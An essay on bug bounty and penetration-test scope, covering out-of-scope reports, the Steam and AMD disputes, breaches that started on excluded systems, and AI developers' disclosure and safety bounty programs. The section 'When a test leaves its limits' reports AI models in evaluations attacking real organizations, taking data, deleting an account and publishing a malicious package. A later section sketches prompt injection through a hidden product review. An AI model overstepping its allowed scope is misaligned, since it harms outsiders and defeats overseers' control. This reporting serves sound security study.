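The client must decide separately whether to fix an out-of-scope flaw, pay for the report, allow its publication and change the scope. *Out of scope findings*, guidance for clients from the bounty platform Intigriti, explains that a client may accept such a report as valid. The bounty is then always zero, but the client can add a bonus, and it can bring the system into scope if researchers keep finding interesting flaws there.

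Clients should decide whether to fix a flaw based on how dangerous it is. If the shop learns that anyone can open the customer list on its test server, it shouldn't delay a fix because the server was out of scope. The simplest fix is probably to switch the server off, and then its scope would no longer matter.

In *How to determine out-of-scope bug bounty assets*, a book excerpt published by TechTarget, security researcher John Jackson proposes three questions for deciding whether to pay for an out-of-scope finding. How serious is the flaw, and could it leak very sensitive data? If not, could it still badly damage the company's reputation? Does the company want to reward this researcher? He would pay for a flaw that gives an outsider control of an administrator's account, but suggests a small bonus or a T-shirt for finding a page that reveals only minor technical details about a server.

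Deciding whether to publish a finding is harder because the client and its users may have different interests. A client that is working on a fix can fairly ask the tester to hold off publishing until users can install it. The case for waiting is much weaker if the client has decided not to fix the flaw, since its users may need the warning to protect themselves.

### Why triage rejects these reports

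On many platforms, the client doesn't see a report until the platform's reviewers have passed it on. Intigriti tells clients that its reviewers usually reject out-of-scope reports. The researcher then receives no bounty or reputation points, and the rejection lowers the researcher's share of valid reports, which helps determine who is invited to private programs.

Suppose the platform divides a researcher's valid reports by all their reports. A researcher with eight valid reports out of ten has a ratio of 80 percent. One out-of-scope rejection would lower it to 73 percent, whereas an accepted report would have raised it to 82 percent. For someone who earns a living from private programs, the lower ratio could cost more than the lost bounty.

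Reviewers have understandable reasons to reject out-of-scope findings. The client has told them what it doesn't want, and they know its systems only from outside, as Jackson points out. A reviewer who sees the password for a shop's test server can't tell whether the database behind it holds real or made-up customer records.

When an out-of-scope report has a clear business impact, Intigriti's reviewers may make an exception and forward it to the client with the severity marked "Undecided". The client then decides whether to accept it, and an accepted report earns reputation points according to its severity. A finding can therefore help or hurt a researcher's record, depending on how one reviewer judges its impact.

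The exception could also encourage researchers to violate the scope, since the surest way to prove impact would be to log in to the excluded server and look at the data. A client can reduce this incentive by asking reviewers to forward any report of a plausible route to sensitive data, even if nobody has followed it.

A researcher who disagrees with a rejection can appeal. *How to appeal a bug bounty submission* (Ayoub, 2026) describes Intigriti's process. The researcher first rereads the feedback and the program's list of exclusions, then adds a comment addressed to the reviewer. If that fails, the researcher can request support through a button under the report. Staff usually acknowledge the request within two working days, and a mediator from outside the triage team investigates. Intigriti won't mediate once a report has been closed for more than three months.

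An outside mediator is a good safeguard against a reviewer who misread the rules. Mediation probably helps less when a researcher thinks the exclusion itself is unwise, because the client wrote the exclusion. Researchers must also keep their reports private while they appeal. Ayoub warns that publishing even part of a report breaks Intigriti's code of conduct and can lead to a complete ban from the program.

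### Valve and the Steam flaws

In 2019 the researcher Vasily Kravets found a way to take full control of a Windows computer through Steam, Valve's game store and launcher. Kravets published the details in Amonitoring's *Steam Windows Client Local Privilege Escalation 0day*, and Tech in Japan has a translation.

Steam installs a background service that runs with the highest privileges in Windows, and any user can start it. When it started, the service gave all users full control over certain entries in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Kravets replaced one of these entries with a link to a protected entry, so the service gave him control of the protected one too. He chose the entry that determines which program Windows runs as its installer and substituted his own program, which Windows then ran with full privileges.

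This kind of attack is called local privilege escalation. The attacker must already be able to run a program with limited rights on the computer, and the attack gives that program full rights. This requirement is easy to meet on a computer with Steam, because Steam is designed to run programs written by people the user doesn't know. A free game from an unknown developer could have used the flaw to turn off the antivirus software.

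| Date in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 15 | Kravets reports the flaw through HackerOne |
| June 16 | A reviewer rejects it as an attack that requires placing files anywhere on the user's computer, then HackerOne reopens it after Kravets objects |
| July 2 | A HackerOne employee confirms the flaw and passes it to Valve |
| July 20 | Kravets receives a second rejection, which adds that the attack requires physical access to the device |
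| August 2 | A HackerOne employee refuses permission to publish |
| August 7 | Kravets publishes the flaw |
| August 13 | Valve releases a fix to all users |
| August 15 | Another researcher shows how to get around the fix |
| August 20 | Valve bans Kravets from its bounty program |

Kravets then published a second privilege escalation flaw. Valve had changed its policy on such reports by August 22, and by August 27 it had released further fixes, lifted the ban and paid a reward, according to Amonitoring's *One more Steam Windows Client Local Privilege Escalation 0day*.

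Valve admitted that rejecting a report of a Steam vulnerability "was a mistake", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Valve admits it mistakenly dismissed Steam security flaw*. Valve said the rules were meant to exclude only cases where someone uses Steam to launch malware already on the computer, with that user's ordinary rights, but people had misinterpreted the rules and excluded a more serious attack.

The intended exclusion was sensible, since malware that runs with the rights it already had gains nothing from Steam. But a hurried first reviewer can't fully explain the July 20 rejection, which came after a HackerOne employee had confirmed the attack. Kravets's objection to the stated reasons was also sound, because his demonstration performed no file operations, and he took "physical access" to mean something like removing the hard drive. RACK911 Labs' *Steam (macOS)* describes a similar case, in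 which Valve's program rejected a report of a flaw on Apple computers and Valve later fixed the flaw without giving credit.

Valve had the report for 36 days before publication without releasing a fix, then released one six days afterward. This strongly suggests that publication changed Valve's priorities, though the speed may also explain why the first fix was so easy to bypass.

### AMD and the updater flaw

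*The RCE that AMD wouldn't fix*, by MrBruh, describes a vulnerability in AMD's automatic updater. The updater fetched its list of available updates over an encrypted connection, but the download links in the list used unencrypted connections. It ran the downloaded files without checking who had made them, so an attacker on the same network could have replaced them with malware.

MrBruh reported the flaw through Intigriti on February 6, 2026. The report was closed as out of scope the same day, and he published his findings. He does not mention an appeal in his account. The post drew wide attention, and the next day AMD's security team told him that it was reviewing the flaw whether or not it qualified for a bounty. AMD asked him to take the post down because it appeared to break the program's terms, and he agreed.

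AMD then decided to fix the flaw, give it a CVE ID and credit MrBruh, but not to pay him. Its reasons were that the flaw affected optional tools and that the attack depended on intercepting network traffic. It also wanted more than the usual 90 days of silence because the problem affected several products and because customers wanted time to review the fixes. After 87 days, MrBruh warned that he would publish on day 100. The two sides settled on June 9, by his count 124 days after his report.

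AMD released its fixes before the disclosure, which came 124 days after the report. AMD (2026) lists fixes for three affected products, released on March 13, May 12 and May 29, 35 to 112 days after the report. MrBruh's complaint that AMD took 124 days to add one letter to a few web addresses is therefore too harsh, and AMD had also changed how the updater worked in at least one product. He had better grounds to object to AMD's claim that the new updater verifies digital signatures. When he checked, he found only a checksum, which catches accidental damage but not deliberate substitution.

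Attackers may not have been able to use the flaw at the time. According to MrBruh, a separate fault made the old updater crash before it reached the vulnerable step. If so, the crash would also have stopped the updater from downloading its own fix. He advised users to uninstall AMD's software and install new versions by hand.

MrBruh estimates that he lost about $10,000 because of the exclusion. AMD rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10. Its April 2026 terms offered $5,000 for a software flaw of that severity and $10,000 for scores of 9.0 or higher. Those terms listed optional tools as unpaid but didn't mention interception attacks.

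AMD's refusal to pay was consistent with what it had told researchers before. In *Thank you for your Interest* (2024), a notice posted soon after its public program opened, AMD welcomed all vulnerability reports but offered bounties only for listed products. Its mistake was to briefly treat the decision not to pay as a decision not to fix the vulnerability.

### Silence after a rejection

AMD's dispute also raised the question of whether a client can reject a report and still forbid its publication. In September 2025, AMD barred participants from disclosing any vulnerability information without its written consent. By late April 2026, the clause applied "even if the report is deemed ineligible for bounty or is out of scope".

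The older clause already covered "any Vulnerability information", so AMD had an argument from the start for applying it to MrBruh. But the same terms defined a vulnerability as a weakness in an "Asset", meaning a product that AMD had put forward for testing, and MrBruh could have replied that an excluded tool was not such a product. The new wording removed that defence. TechSpot, citing the hardware outlet Gamers Nexus, reported that AMD changed the terms after MrBruh's post and had seemingly accused him of breaking a rule that didn't yet exist. Given the older clause, that goes somewhat too far, and the two versions of the terms don't show whether AMD made the change before or after February.

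The clause has no time limit. Read literally, it would let AMD reject a report, leave the flaw in place and keep the researcher silent indefinitely. Careful researchers will obey the rule, but the penalties, which include disqualification from bounties and removal from the program, won't deter researchers who are angry or have little interest in future AMD bounties.

The shop could write a fairer rule that lets researchers publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, or earlier if the shop releases a fix or tells them it won't make one. If the shop needed longer, it would have to explain why and propose a date.

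### Does paying for excluded findings cause harm?

According to Jackson's excerpt, managers who refuse to pay for out-of-scope findings mainly worry that paying would encourage people to hack forbidden systems for money, and that paying once would oblige them to pay every time. Jackson replies that refusing leads companies to overlook important research, and that a breach would cost far more than a reward. Both positions are opinions, without figures on how researchers behave under either policy.

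The worry about unsafe probing depends on where the research takes place. Kravets and MrBruh studied software that anyone can install, so paying them would not have encouraged anyone to break into a live system. The worry is much more serious for a server full of customer data. In Jackson's example, a researcher finds an administrator's login details on an excluded website, logs in and sees clients' addresses. Jackson would pay for that discovery, but the payment would also reward the login and could encourage other researchers to do the same.

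A client can avoid this by tying the reward to where the researcher stopped. The shop could promise to consider a bonus for any serious flaw in an excluded system if the researcher reported it at the first sign, and to pay nothing to anyone who continued past that point. Someone who found the password could then earn a bonus only by reporting it without logging in. Because the bonus is discretionary, paying it once doesn't oblige the shop to pay again. A larger client could go further and make some flaws in other companies' code eligible for awards, as Microsoft did.

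The Valve and AMD cases support part of the opposing claim, that refusal leads to publication. In both, the researcher published after a rejection that left no prospect of a fix. But MrBruh took his post down once AMD began reviewing the flaw, and kept it down for months after learning that AMD wouldn't pay. The refusal to act seems to have mattered more than the refusal to pay. Kravets also returned to private reporting after Valve lifted the ban. Amonitoring's *Third Steam Windows Client vulnerability, but not 0day* describes a third report, sent through HackerOne, which went "rather well".

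These cases can't show how often rejection leads to publication, because they became known only through publication. Researchers leave no public trace if they stop reporting to a client after a rejection, or if they read the exclusions, expect a penalty and never send the report. The safest conclusion is that a client with little money can refuse to pay for a report but should still read it, fix serious flaws and explain its decision.

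### When a test leaves its limits

Testers sometimes go beyond the agreed scope. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's AI models broke into real organizations during tests. Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September 2026 that added a fourth incident. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by Irregular, a testing partner, had left a connection open.

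| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It couldn't retrieve the flag from its fictional target and found a real company with nearly the same name | Took user data and, in one run, deleted a user's account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to plant a malicious software package for the fictional target to install | Published the package in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, and used one system's leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
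| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically | Broke into neighboring systems, then stopped when it recognized a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It disabled its own target by accident, and the command to abandon the task didn't work | Gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information |

None of the models broke a written scope, because the instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope or limit where to search. The statement that there was no internet access served as both a scope and a barrier, but it was false. In its written reasoning, Opus 4.7 treated the real company as part of the exercise because the model could reach it and the name matched. Human testers confirm who owns a target before an attack to prevent this mistake.

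Anthropic's later experiments give less reason for confidence in its July suggestion that clear instructions about scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points near its harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without the message. It stopped 90 percent of the time when the message was the last thing it had read, 55 percent when one turn of its own work followed the message, and 40 percent when three turns did.

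A written limit thus had a real effect, but it faded quickly, which is worrying when a run lasts 10 to 34 hours. These replays began after the model had already started on a harmful course, so a scope stated at the beginning might hold better. But Anthropic also built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of them, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent.

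The obvious remedy is to enforce the scope technically, for example with a firewall that lets test traffic reach only the listed addresses. This would help human testers too, since it would block traffic to a stranger's server if they mistyped an address. Someone also has to check that the barrier works. Anthropic and Irregular had not adequately verified the connections or watched the tests in real time. Anthropic discovered the first three incidents only when it searched its records in July, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organizations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions.

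Testers also need an acceptable way to give up. The early Opus 4.6 model tried to abandon its impossible task eight times. When researchers replayed the internal research model's run with a clear option to end the task without penalty, it took that option every time within four turns of finding its target gone. A contract for human testers should treat "we could not reach the goal" as a valid result, so that nobody goes looking for another target in the last two days of the engagement.

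Barriers can also fail. In a separate incident disclosed in July, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and reach Hugging Face's live systems. Some tests also need a live connection. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in another test where the model took unauthorized actions. In such tests, testers can still restrict which addresses the model may reach and assign someone to watch the traffic and cut the connection.

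## What excluded systems have hidden

Penetration testers often warn that serious vulnerabilities lie just outside the agreed scope. The warning is plausible because clients tend to leave out machines that they have forgotten, can't safely test or don't own, and attackers look for the same machines. Several well-documented breaches began on such machines. Establishing that a client had excluded the particular system from a test is harder, and estimating how often that happens is harder still.

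### Forgotten and test systems

The most direct evidence comes from LevelBlue's *Missing Critical Vulnerabilities Through Narrow Scoping*, which describes two tests of the same network. The first covered every address the client believed was in use, and the testers reported almost nothing. For the second, the client let them search the whole local network for active addresses. They found some that the client had not known about, with flaws that, according to LevelBlue, would have let an attacker easily take over the network.

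The first report was accurate about the machines it covered. Testers had already examined them several times, and the client had fixed the problems they found. Each round therefore left the listed machines safer and a little less representative of the network. This is a single undated case from a company that sells security tests, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

A machine can drop off a list without anyone noticing. A retired server may stay plugged in on standby and start again after a power cut. One computer may have several addresses, including one for remote management that its owner doesn't know is active, so a client can put a server in scope and still leave out one of the ways into it.

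In late 2023 a forgotten account gave attackers a way into Microsoft. The company identified them as Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) describes the path:

1. The attackers tried a few common passwords on a limited number of accounts. They kept the number of attempts low and sent their traffic through home internet connections to avoid notice.
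2. One password worked. It opened an old account in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users. The account did not require a second proof of identity.
3. From there they took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems.
4. They created more applications, and a new user account to approve those applications' access to the corporate systems.
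5. They used the old test application to give the new ones a role that opens mailboxes in Microsoft's email service.
6. They then went after corporate email accounts.

The attackers copied emails and attachments from senior leaders and from cybersecurity and legal staff, according to Microsoft (2024). The company detected the attack on January 12, 2024, and at first saw no evidence that the attackers had reached its source code. By March, it had found that they were using information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems (quoted in Dissent, 2024, *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard*).

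Microsoft doesn't say whether any earlier test had covered or excluded the tenant. Clients often leave out old test environments like this one because they seem unimportant judging by the data they hold. This one was dangerous because an application in it had access to something outside it. Microsoft said the attack didn't result from a vulnerability in its products, so even with the tenant in scope, testers who looked only for software bugs could have missed the problem.

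Microsoft's cleanup gives an idea of how much a large company can forget. By September 2024 the company had removed 5.75 million inactive tenants and 730,000 unused applications, according to *Securing our future* (2024). By July 2026 it had removed 1.4 million applications, according to *Securing our future* (2026). Nobody could write a reliable scope for that many unused systems from memory. Deleting an unused system is also cheaper than testing it, and afterward nobody has to decide whether it is in scope.

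### Suppliers

In November and December 2013, thieves stole 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target, along with contact details for up to 70 million people. They reportedly got in with a login stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor. The fullest public reconstruction is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Committee staff wrote it from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own forensic investigation, so parts of the thieves' path are uncertain.

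| When | What the attackers did | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| At least two months before the breach | Sent infected emails to Fazio and stole its login for Target's network | Which malware they used |
| November 12 | Entered Target's network | Whether they came in through the billing system for suppliers, as a former member of Target's security team thought likely |
| By November 15 | Reached the tills | How they got there, possibly with a default account in a management program |
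| November 15 to 30 | Installed malware that copied card data from the tills' memory | Little |
| From December 2 | Sent the data to outside servers | Where all of those servers were |

*Statement on Target data breach by HVAC vendor Fazio Mechanical Services* (Dissent, 2014) reproduces the company's denial that it monitored or controlled Target's heating and refrigeration remotely. Fazio said it used its connection only for billing, contracts and project management. A client deciding which connections matter could easily have passed over one used for invoices.

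Target told investors that in the fall of 2013 an independent assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" compliant with the applicable standards. The supplier billing system was apparently outside that portion. But this was a compliance assessment, and the Senate Commerce Committee doesn't say whether any penetration test had excluded the billing system. The case is good evidence that an assessment can leave out the place where an attack begins, but weaker evidence about penetration tests.

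Limited scope was only part of the failure. The tills handled card data, so they were presumably within the assessment's scope, but the malware still worked there. Staff didn't act on urgent alerts that Target's security software raised as the attackers installed their tools. A wider assessment might have exposed the route to the tills, but Target could have stopped the theft without one by acting on those alerts.

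Target could not authorize testers to attack Fazio's email, but it could have given them a supplier's login to Target's billing system and asked how far they could get. The test is based on the assumption that a supplier will eventually lose a password, and most clients can run it without anyone else's permission.

### Connections between systems

Sometimes each system looks secure by itself, and the weakness is in the access one has to another. In 2025 attackers entered the code repositories of Salesloft, a software company, and later the cloud environment of its Drift product, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025). From that environment they stole access tokens, which let one program use another without a password. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Drift connected to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records, and that the attackers used the tokens to copy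 those records. A thorough test of a customer's own network could have missed this route entirely.

Verizon found that many of the year's publicized cloud incidents involving suppliers resulted from missing multifactor authentication, credentials that nobody had replaced, or excessive permissions. A client can look for some of these problems without attacking anyone, by listing every outside program with access to its data. It can then remove the programs it no longer uses and reduce the others' permissions.

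Government red teams have also crossed boundaries that clients use to divide up their tests. CISA has published accounts of several:

- At a federal agency in early 2023, testers got in through an unpatched web server and separately used deceptive emails to enter the Windows network. They then moved on to an outside partner through trust relationships between the two organizations' systems, according to CISA.
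- At a large infrastructure organization with mature security, testers moved between several geographically separate sites, as CISA (2023) reported.
- At another infrastructure organization, they found a web shell, a small program that gives remote control of a web server. A different firm had left it there after an earlier security assessment. From that start they reached sensitive business systems, according to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024).
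- In simultaneous tests at two organizations, they took full control of both Windows networks, according to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*. One organization learned of it only when CISA told it. Their routes included default passwords and Windows' certificate service, according to SC Media's *CISA red team finds critical infrastructure vulnerabilities*.

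The four advisories cover five organizations. They show that an attack route can cross from one site to another, or from an organization into its partner, and a client might otherwise end a test at either boundary. They don't show how often this happens, because at least three of the five organizations had asked for the test and CISA decides which results to publish.

The web shell is evidence against a simple version of the claim about scope. The earlier assessors had presumably worked on that server, so it had been in scope for an earlier test, and their work created the opening. GSA's ban on keeping access after a test ends addresses this danger.

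### Forbidden methods

A client can also hide a weakness by forbidding the method that would expose it. Verizon found that, of about 20,000 breaches not caused by mistakes or misuse by insiders, 16 percent began with phishing (deceptive emails or texts) and another 6 percent with pretexting, where the attacker invents a story to talk the victim into helping, often by phone. Testers who are barred from deceiving staff therefore can't reproduce the first step of roughly one in five of these breaches.

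Stolen or guessed passwords were the first step in 13 percent of the same breaches, but they played some part in 39 percent. The attack on Microsoft began with guessed passwords, a method that CISA and its partners suggest prohibiting in disclosure programs. The attack on Target reportedly began with deceptive emails. Common program rules would have barred a tester from taking the first step in either attack, even with every system in scope. The method was also part of the reason AMD refused to pay for the updater flaw, which an attacker could exploit only by intercepting network traffic.

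If a client bans deception in a contracted test, it can still learn much of what it would have missed by giving testers an ordinary employee's account and having them proceed as if they had obtained it by deception. This shows the client what an intruder could reach, but not how easily staff fall for a deceptive phone call or how quickly they report one.

### What Verizon's 48 percent counts

People arguing for wider scope are most likely to cite Verizon's finding that 48 percent of breaches involved a third party. The share was 30 percent in the previous edition and 15 percent in the one before, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). According to the executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the latest figure comes from more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, reported by almost a hundred contributors and covering October 2024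 to November 2025. A breach means a confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorized, so an attack that only shuts down a website doesn't count.

"Third party" covers three quite different relationships, and a client's ability to test differs in each:

| The supplier's part in the breach | Verizon's example | What the client could have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Its software had a flaw or a hidden back door, and the attackers entered the client's own systems | SolarWinds | The software, on the client's own machines |
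| It stored the client's data | Snowflake | The client's accounts with the supplier, but not the supplier's systems without its consent |
| It had a connection into the client's network | Target | The client's end of the connection |

The 48 percent figure is a poor measure of what lies outside scope because of the cases in the first row. If attackers exploit a bug in a purchased program running on a company's own server, the breach involves a third party, but the server may have been in scope. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31 percent of breaches not caused by mistakes or misuse, and Verizon places most of the cases that involved only such an exploit in the first row. A large part of the 48 percent could therefore involve systems that clients are free to test.

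Part of the increase may reflect a change in which breaches Verizon counted, because for this edition it added contributors and collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. The share also varies by industry, from 32 percent in healthcare to 61 percent in manufacturing. The figures are a good reason to ask what suppliers can reach, but they don't show that the clients' tests were too narrow.

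### How exclusions break up an attack path

Even a modest exclusion can keep testers from following many attack paths to the end. Suppose a client excludes a fifth of its systems, and an attack takes three steps, each on a system chosen at random. Each step has a 0.8 chance of falling on a system in scope, so testers could follow only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, of such paths from end to end. For paths of five steps, the share falls to about 33 percent.

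In a small network, the chance that all three steps of an attack are in scope is slightly lower if each step needs a different system. With ten systems, two of them excluded, the chance is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47 percent.

Real exclusions aren't random, however, because clients tend to leave out machines that are fragile, belong to a supplier or are another team's responsibility. These invented cases show how much the choice matters when a client excludes a fifth of its systems:

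| What the client excludes | Calculation | Paths testers can follow end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Systems picked at random | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 51% |
| Old and exposed systems, where half of all attacks start | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 32% |
| Isolated machines, each step having a 5% chance of landing on one | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 | 86% |
| A separate business unit, where a fifth of attacks both start and finish | 0.8 | 80% |

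The second row is probably closest to a client that excludes fragile or supplier-owned systems, because those are attractive places for attackers to start. The 51 percent figure is too optimistic for that client and too pessimistic for one that excludes only machines confirmed to have no useful connections. Microsoft's test tenant might have seemed to belong in the third row until someone looked at the application's permissions. If a client excludes the database that attackers want, testers can't complete any path to it, even if the client excludes nothing else.

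Testers may help close an attack path even if they can't follow it to the end. The Senate staff analyzed the Target breach with a model from the defense company Lockheed Martin, in which a defender can stop an attack by blocking any one of its steps. In the random case, all three steps fall on excluded systems in only 0.8 percent of paths (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so testers can examine at least one step of nearly every path and may find a flaw there that the client can fix. But the client may put off repairing a moderate flaw for months if nobody was allowed to show that it led to the customer list.

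### How often the worst flaws are outside

Researchers would need to test excluded and included systems with equal effort and compare the results to measure how often severe flaws lie outside scope. Neither Verizon nor CISA's advisories provide that comparison. Verizon's main categories for breaches cover who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and how, but not the scope of earlier tests. LevelBlue compares two scopes, but on one network, where the client had already fixed the flaws that earlier tests found on the listed machines.

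Breach reports also don't show whether testers weren't allowed to look for a flaw, missed it, or reported it to a client that didn't fix it. The last group may be large. In 2025, more than 13,000 organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities that scanners detected from CISA's list of those known to be exploited, and the median full repair took 43 days, according to Verizon. For many of these organizations, faster patching would probably prevent more breaches than a wider test would.

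Bounty platforms may have the best data for a proper study because they can count the reports they reject as out of scope, but they can't count the ones researchers never send.

### When a narrow test finds more

A narrow test also gives testers more time for each system on a fixed budget. *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments* warns that an overly wide or vague scope can make a test unnecessarily expensive.

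Suppose a client has ten days of testing for twenty systems, with twenty serious flaws among them. Suppose also that testers find 40 percent of a system's flaws in half a day and 80 percent in two days. If they spend half a day on each system, they find eight flaws. If they spend two days on each of five systems, they find more than eight only if those five contain more than half of the flaws.

That may well be true of a company with a few complicated applications and fifteen simple machines, especially if nobody has tested the applications before. It was clearly not true of LevelBlue's client, whose listed systems had already been tested and repaired several times. The advantage of a narrow test shrinks each time the client repeats it on the same systems. A client that wants depth could still spend the first of its ten days searching for machines missing from its list, which would leave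 almost two days for each of the five it cares about most.

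## What AI developers allow outside testers to probe

Like other companies, AI developers have websites, databases and staff accounts that intruders can attack. Their models can also do harm while every server works as intended, for example by explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. Security bounties and disclosure policies cover the computer systems. Separate bounties cover some unsafe model behavior, and contracted evaluators may test a model before its release. In late 2026, developers restrict outside testing least for their ordinary systems and most for unreleased models.

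### Security flaws

OpenAI raised its security bounties in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product now earns a base reward of up to $30,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The core products include ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API Platform, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. An exceptional critical finding can earn a base reward of up to $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

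The $100,000 maximum predates the change, so most of the new money goes to less exceptional findings. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also multiplies the reward for a high-quality report, pays larger bonuses to researchers in higher tiers of a five-tier loyalty program, and plans short campaigns with extra money for testing new features. It will raise rewards paid in the 30 days before the announcement to the new rates if they were lower.

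GitHub had responded to poor reports four months earlier by cutting public rewards and limiting newcomers' submissions. OpenAI's quality multiplier addresses the same problem without excluding newcomers, who can earn it on a first report if they provide a reliable demonstration. The loyalty program, however, favors established researchers.

OpenAI also hires testers. In November 2026, it announced a "security sprint" in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral will join OpenAI staff in using the company's models to attack its defenses.

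Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, sets out the company's rules for security researchers. It covers every internet-facing system that Anthropic owns, operates or controls, so a forgotten server would be in scope. Suppliers' systems are out of scope, even at an address under Anthropic's domain. Researchers who are unsure can ask by email.

Many of Anthropic's exclusions, such as flooding, physical intrusion and deceiving staff, also appear in other programs. The company also excludes widely publicized flaws that have no patch or have had one for less than 30 days. This is fair, since it presumably knows about them and needs time to install any patch.

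Anthropic's exclusion of "dependency hijacking" is harder to defend. In this attack, someone puts malicious code into a package that the target's software downloads, much as Claude Mythos 5 did in one of Anthropic's tests. Nobody should try this on a live company without permission, but Anthropic could invite reports of packages that an attacker could hijack. Microsoft pays for reports of critical flaws in open-source components that affect its online services.

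Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to credit the researcher, with permission, if it publishes the flaw. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports under this policy, and researchers may not make payment a condition of disclosing what they found. People on US sanctions lists or living in sanctioned countries can't take part.

Anthropic requires researchers to keep a flaw secret until it gives them written notice, yet it also says that it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. The policy sets no deadline for the notice, so a researcher may have to wait indefinitely to publish. A 90-day limit would solve this. Anthropic does let researchers report flaws shared with other AI services to the companies that run them.

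### Bounties for unsafe behavior

OpenAI originally kept model behavior out of its bounty program. In its 2023 rules, TechTarget reported, OpenAI said that safety problems were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and asked researchers to submit them through a separate form. OpenAI's policy for assigning CVE IDs likewise covers technical flaws that could compromise its systems, software or data, but not false statements by a model or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules).

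On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security flaws. OpenAI (2026) lists what it covers:

- text from an attacker that reliably hijacks a user's AI agent, making it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information
- an OpenAI agent doing something forbidden on OpenAI's own website at scale
- other actions by an agent that could plausibly cause material harm
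- model output that reveals proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and other leaks of company secrets
- ways around account controls, such as checks against automated use or a suspension.

Several of these protect OpenAI more than its users. For example, a leak about how a model reasons would help competitors but might not harm any customer. The program still meaningfully expands the scope of testing, because an agent can cause damage even when the server it runs on has no flaw. It covers products such as the Atlas browser and Codex, according to SecurityWeek, and runs on the bounty platform Bugcrowd.

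GitHub's bug bounty program generally excludes prompt injection if the user chose to give the AI tool the attacker's text. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injection if the text comes from a third party and the attack works at least half the time.

Suppose someone hides instructions in a product review on a shop's website, and a customer's AI browser reads them and sends the customer's home address to the attacker. A researcher tries the attack 20 times and it works six times. That 30 percent success rate is below the program's threshold, so the report doesn't qualify. But if 1,000 customers' browsers read the review, the attacker would get about 300 addresses. The threshold helps reviewers discard flukes, but it is a poor measure of harm when an attack can reach many people.

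OpenAI also doesn't specify in its announcement how many attempts a researcher must make. If an attack has a 50 percent success rate, ten attempts will produce fewer than five successes about 38 percent of the time, so a researcher should run many more than ten. OpenAI could ask for a minimum number of trials and set a lower threshold for attacks that expose sensitive data.

OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may accept a flaw outside the listed categories if the flaw gives a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps."

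The second condition is difficult for researchers, who can see what the model does but usually not how OpenAI would fix it. It can also work against users, because when two behaviors are equally harmful, the one OpenAI doesn't know how to fix is more worrying but less likely to earn a reward.

Rewards go up to $7,500, according to Quinn, while a security flaw can earn up to $100,000 before bonuses, so professional bounty researchers will probably concentrate on OpenAI's servers. Reviewers can move a report between the two programs, so a researcher who submits to the wrong one shouldn't lose the reward.

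Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with what the models write, but it welcomes reports of jailbreaks and other safety issues at a separate email address. The exclusion therefore redirects these reports instead of refusing them. The policy promises legal protection only for research that follows it, so people who report these issues may not be protected. Anthropic also runs a separate bounty for model safety.

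OpenAI also selects outside researchers for a red-teaming network and hires them for particular jobs, as Johnson describes. Researchers apply to join, and some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. A bounty researcher can choose what to examine within the published scope, whereas OpenAI decides which network members to call on and for what. Researchers interested in safety and misuse can apply to a different access program.

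### The biology bounty

OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks, under much tighter conditions. In April 2026 it opened a program for GPT-5.5, described in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Researchers had to find one universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology safety questions, starting from a fresh conversation and without triggering OpenAI's moderation. The first person to succeed would receive $25,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success.

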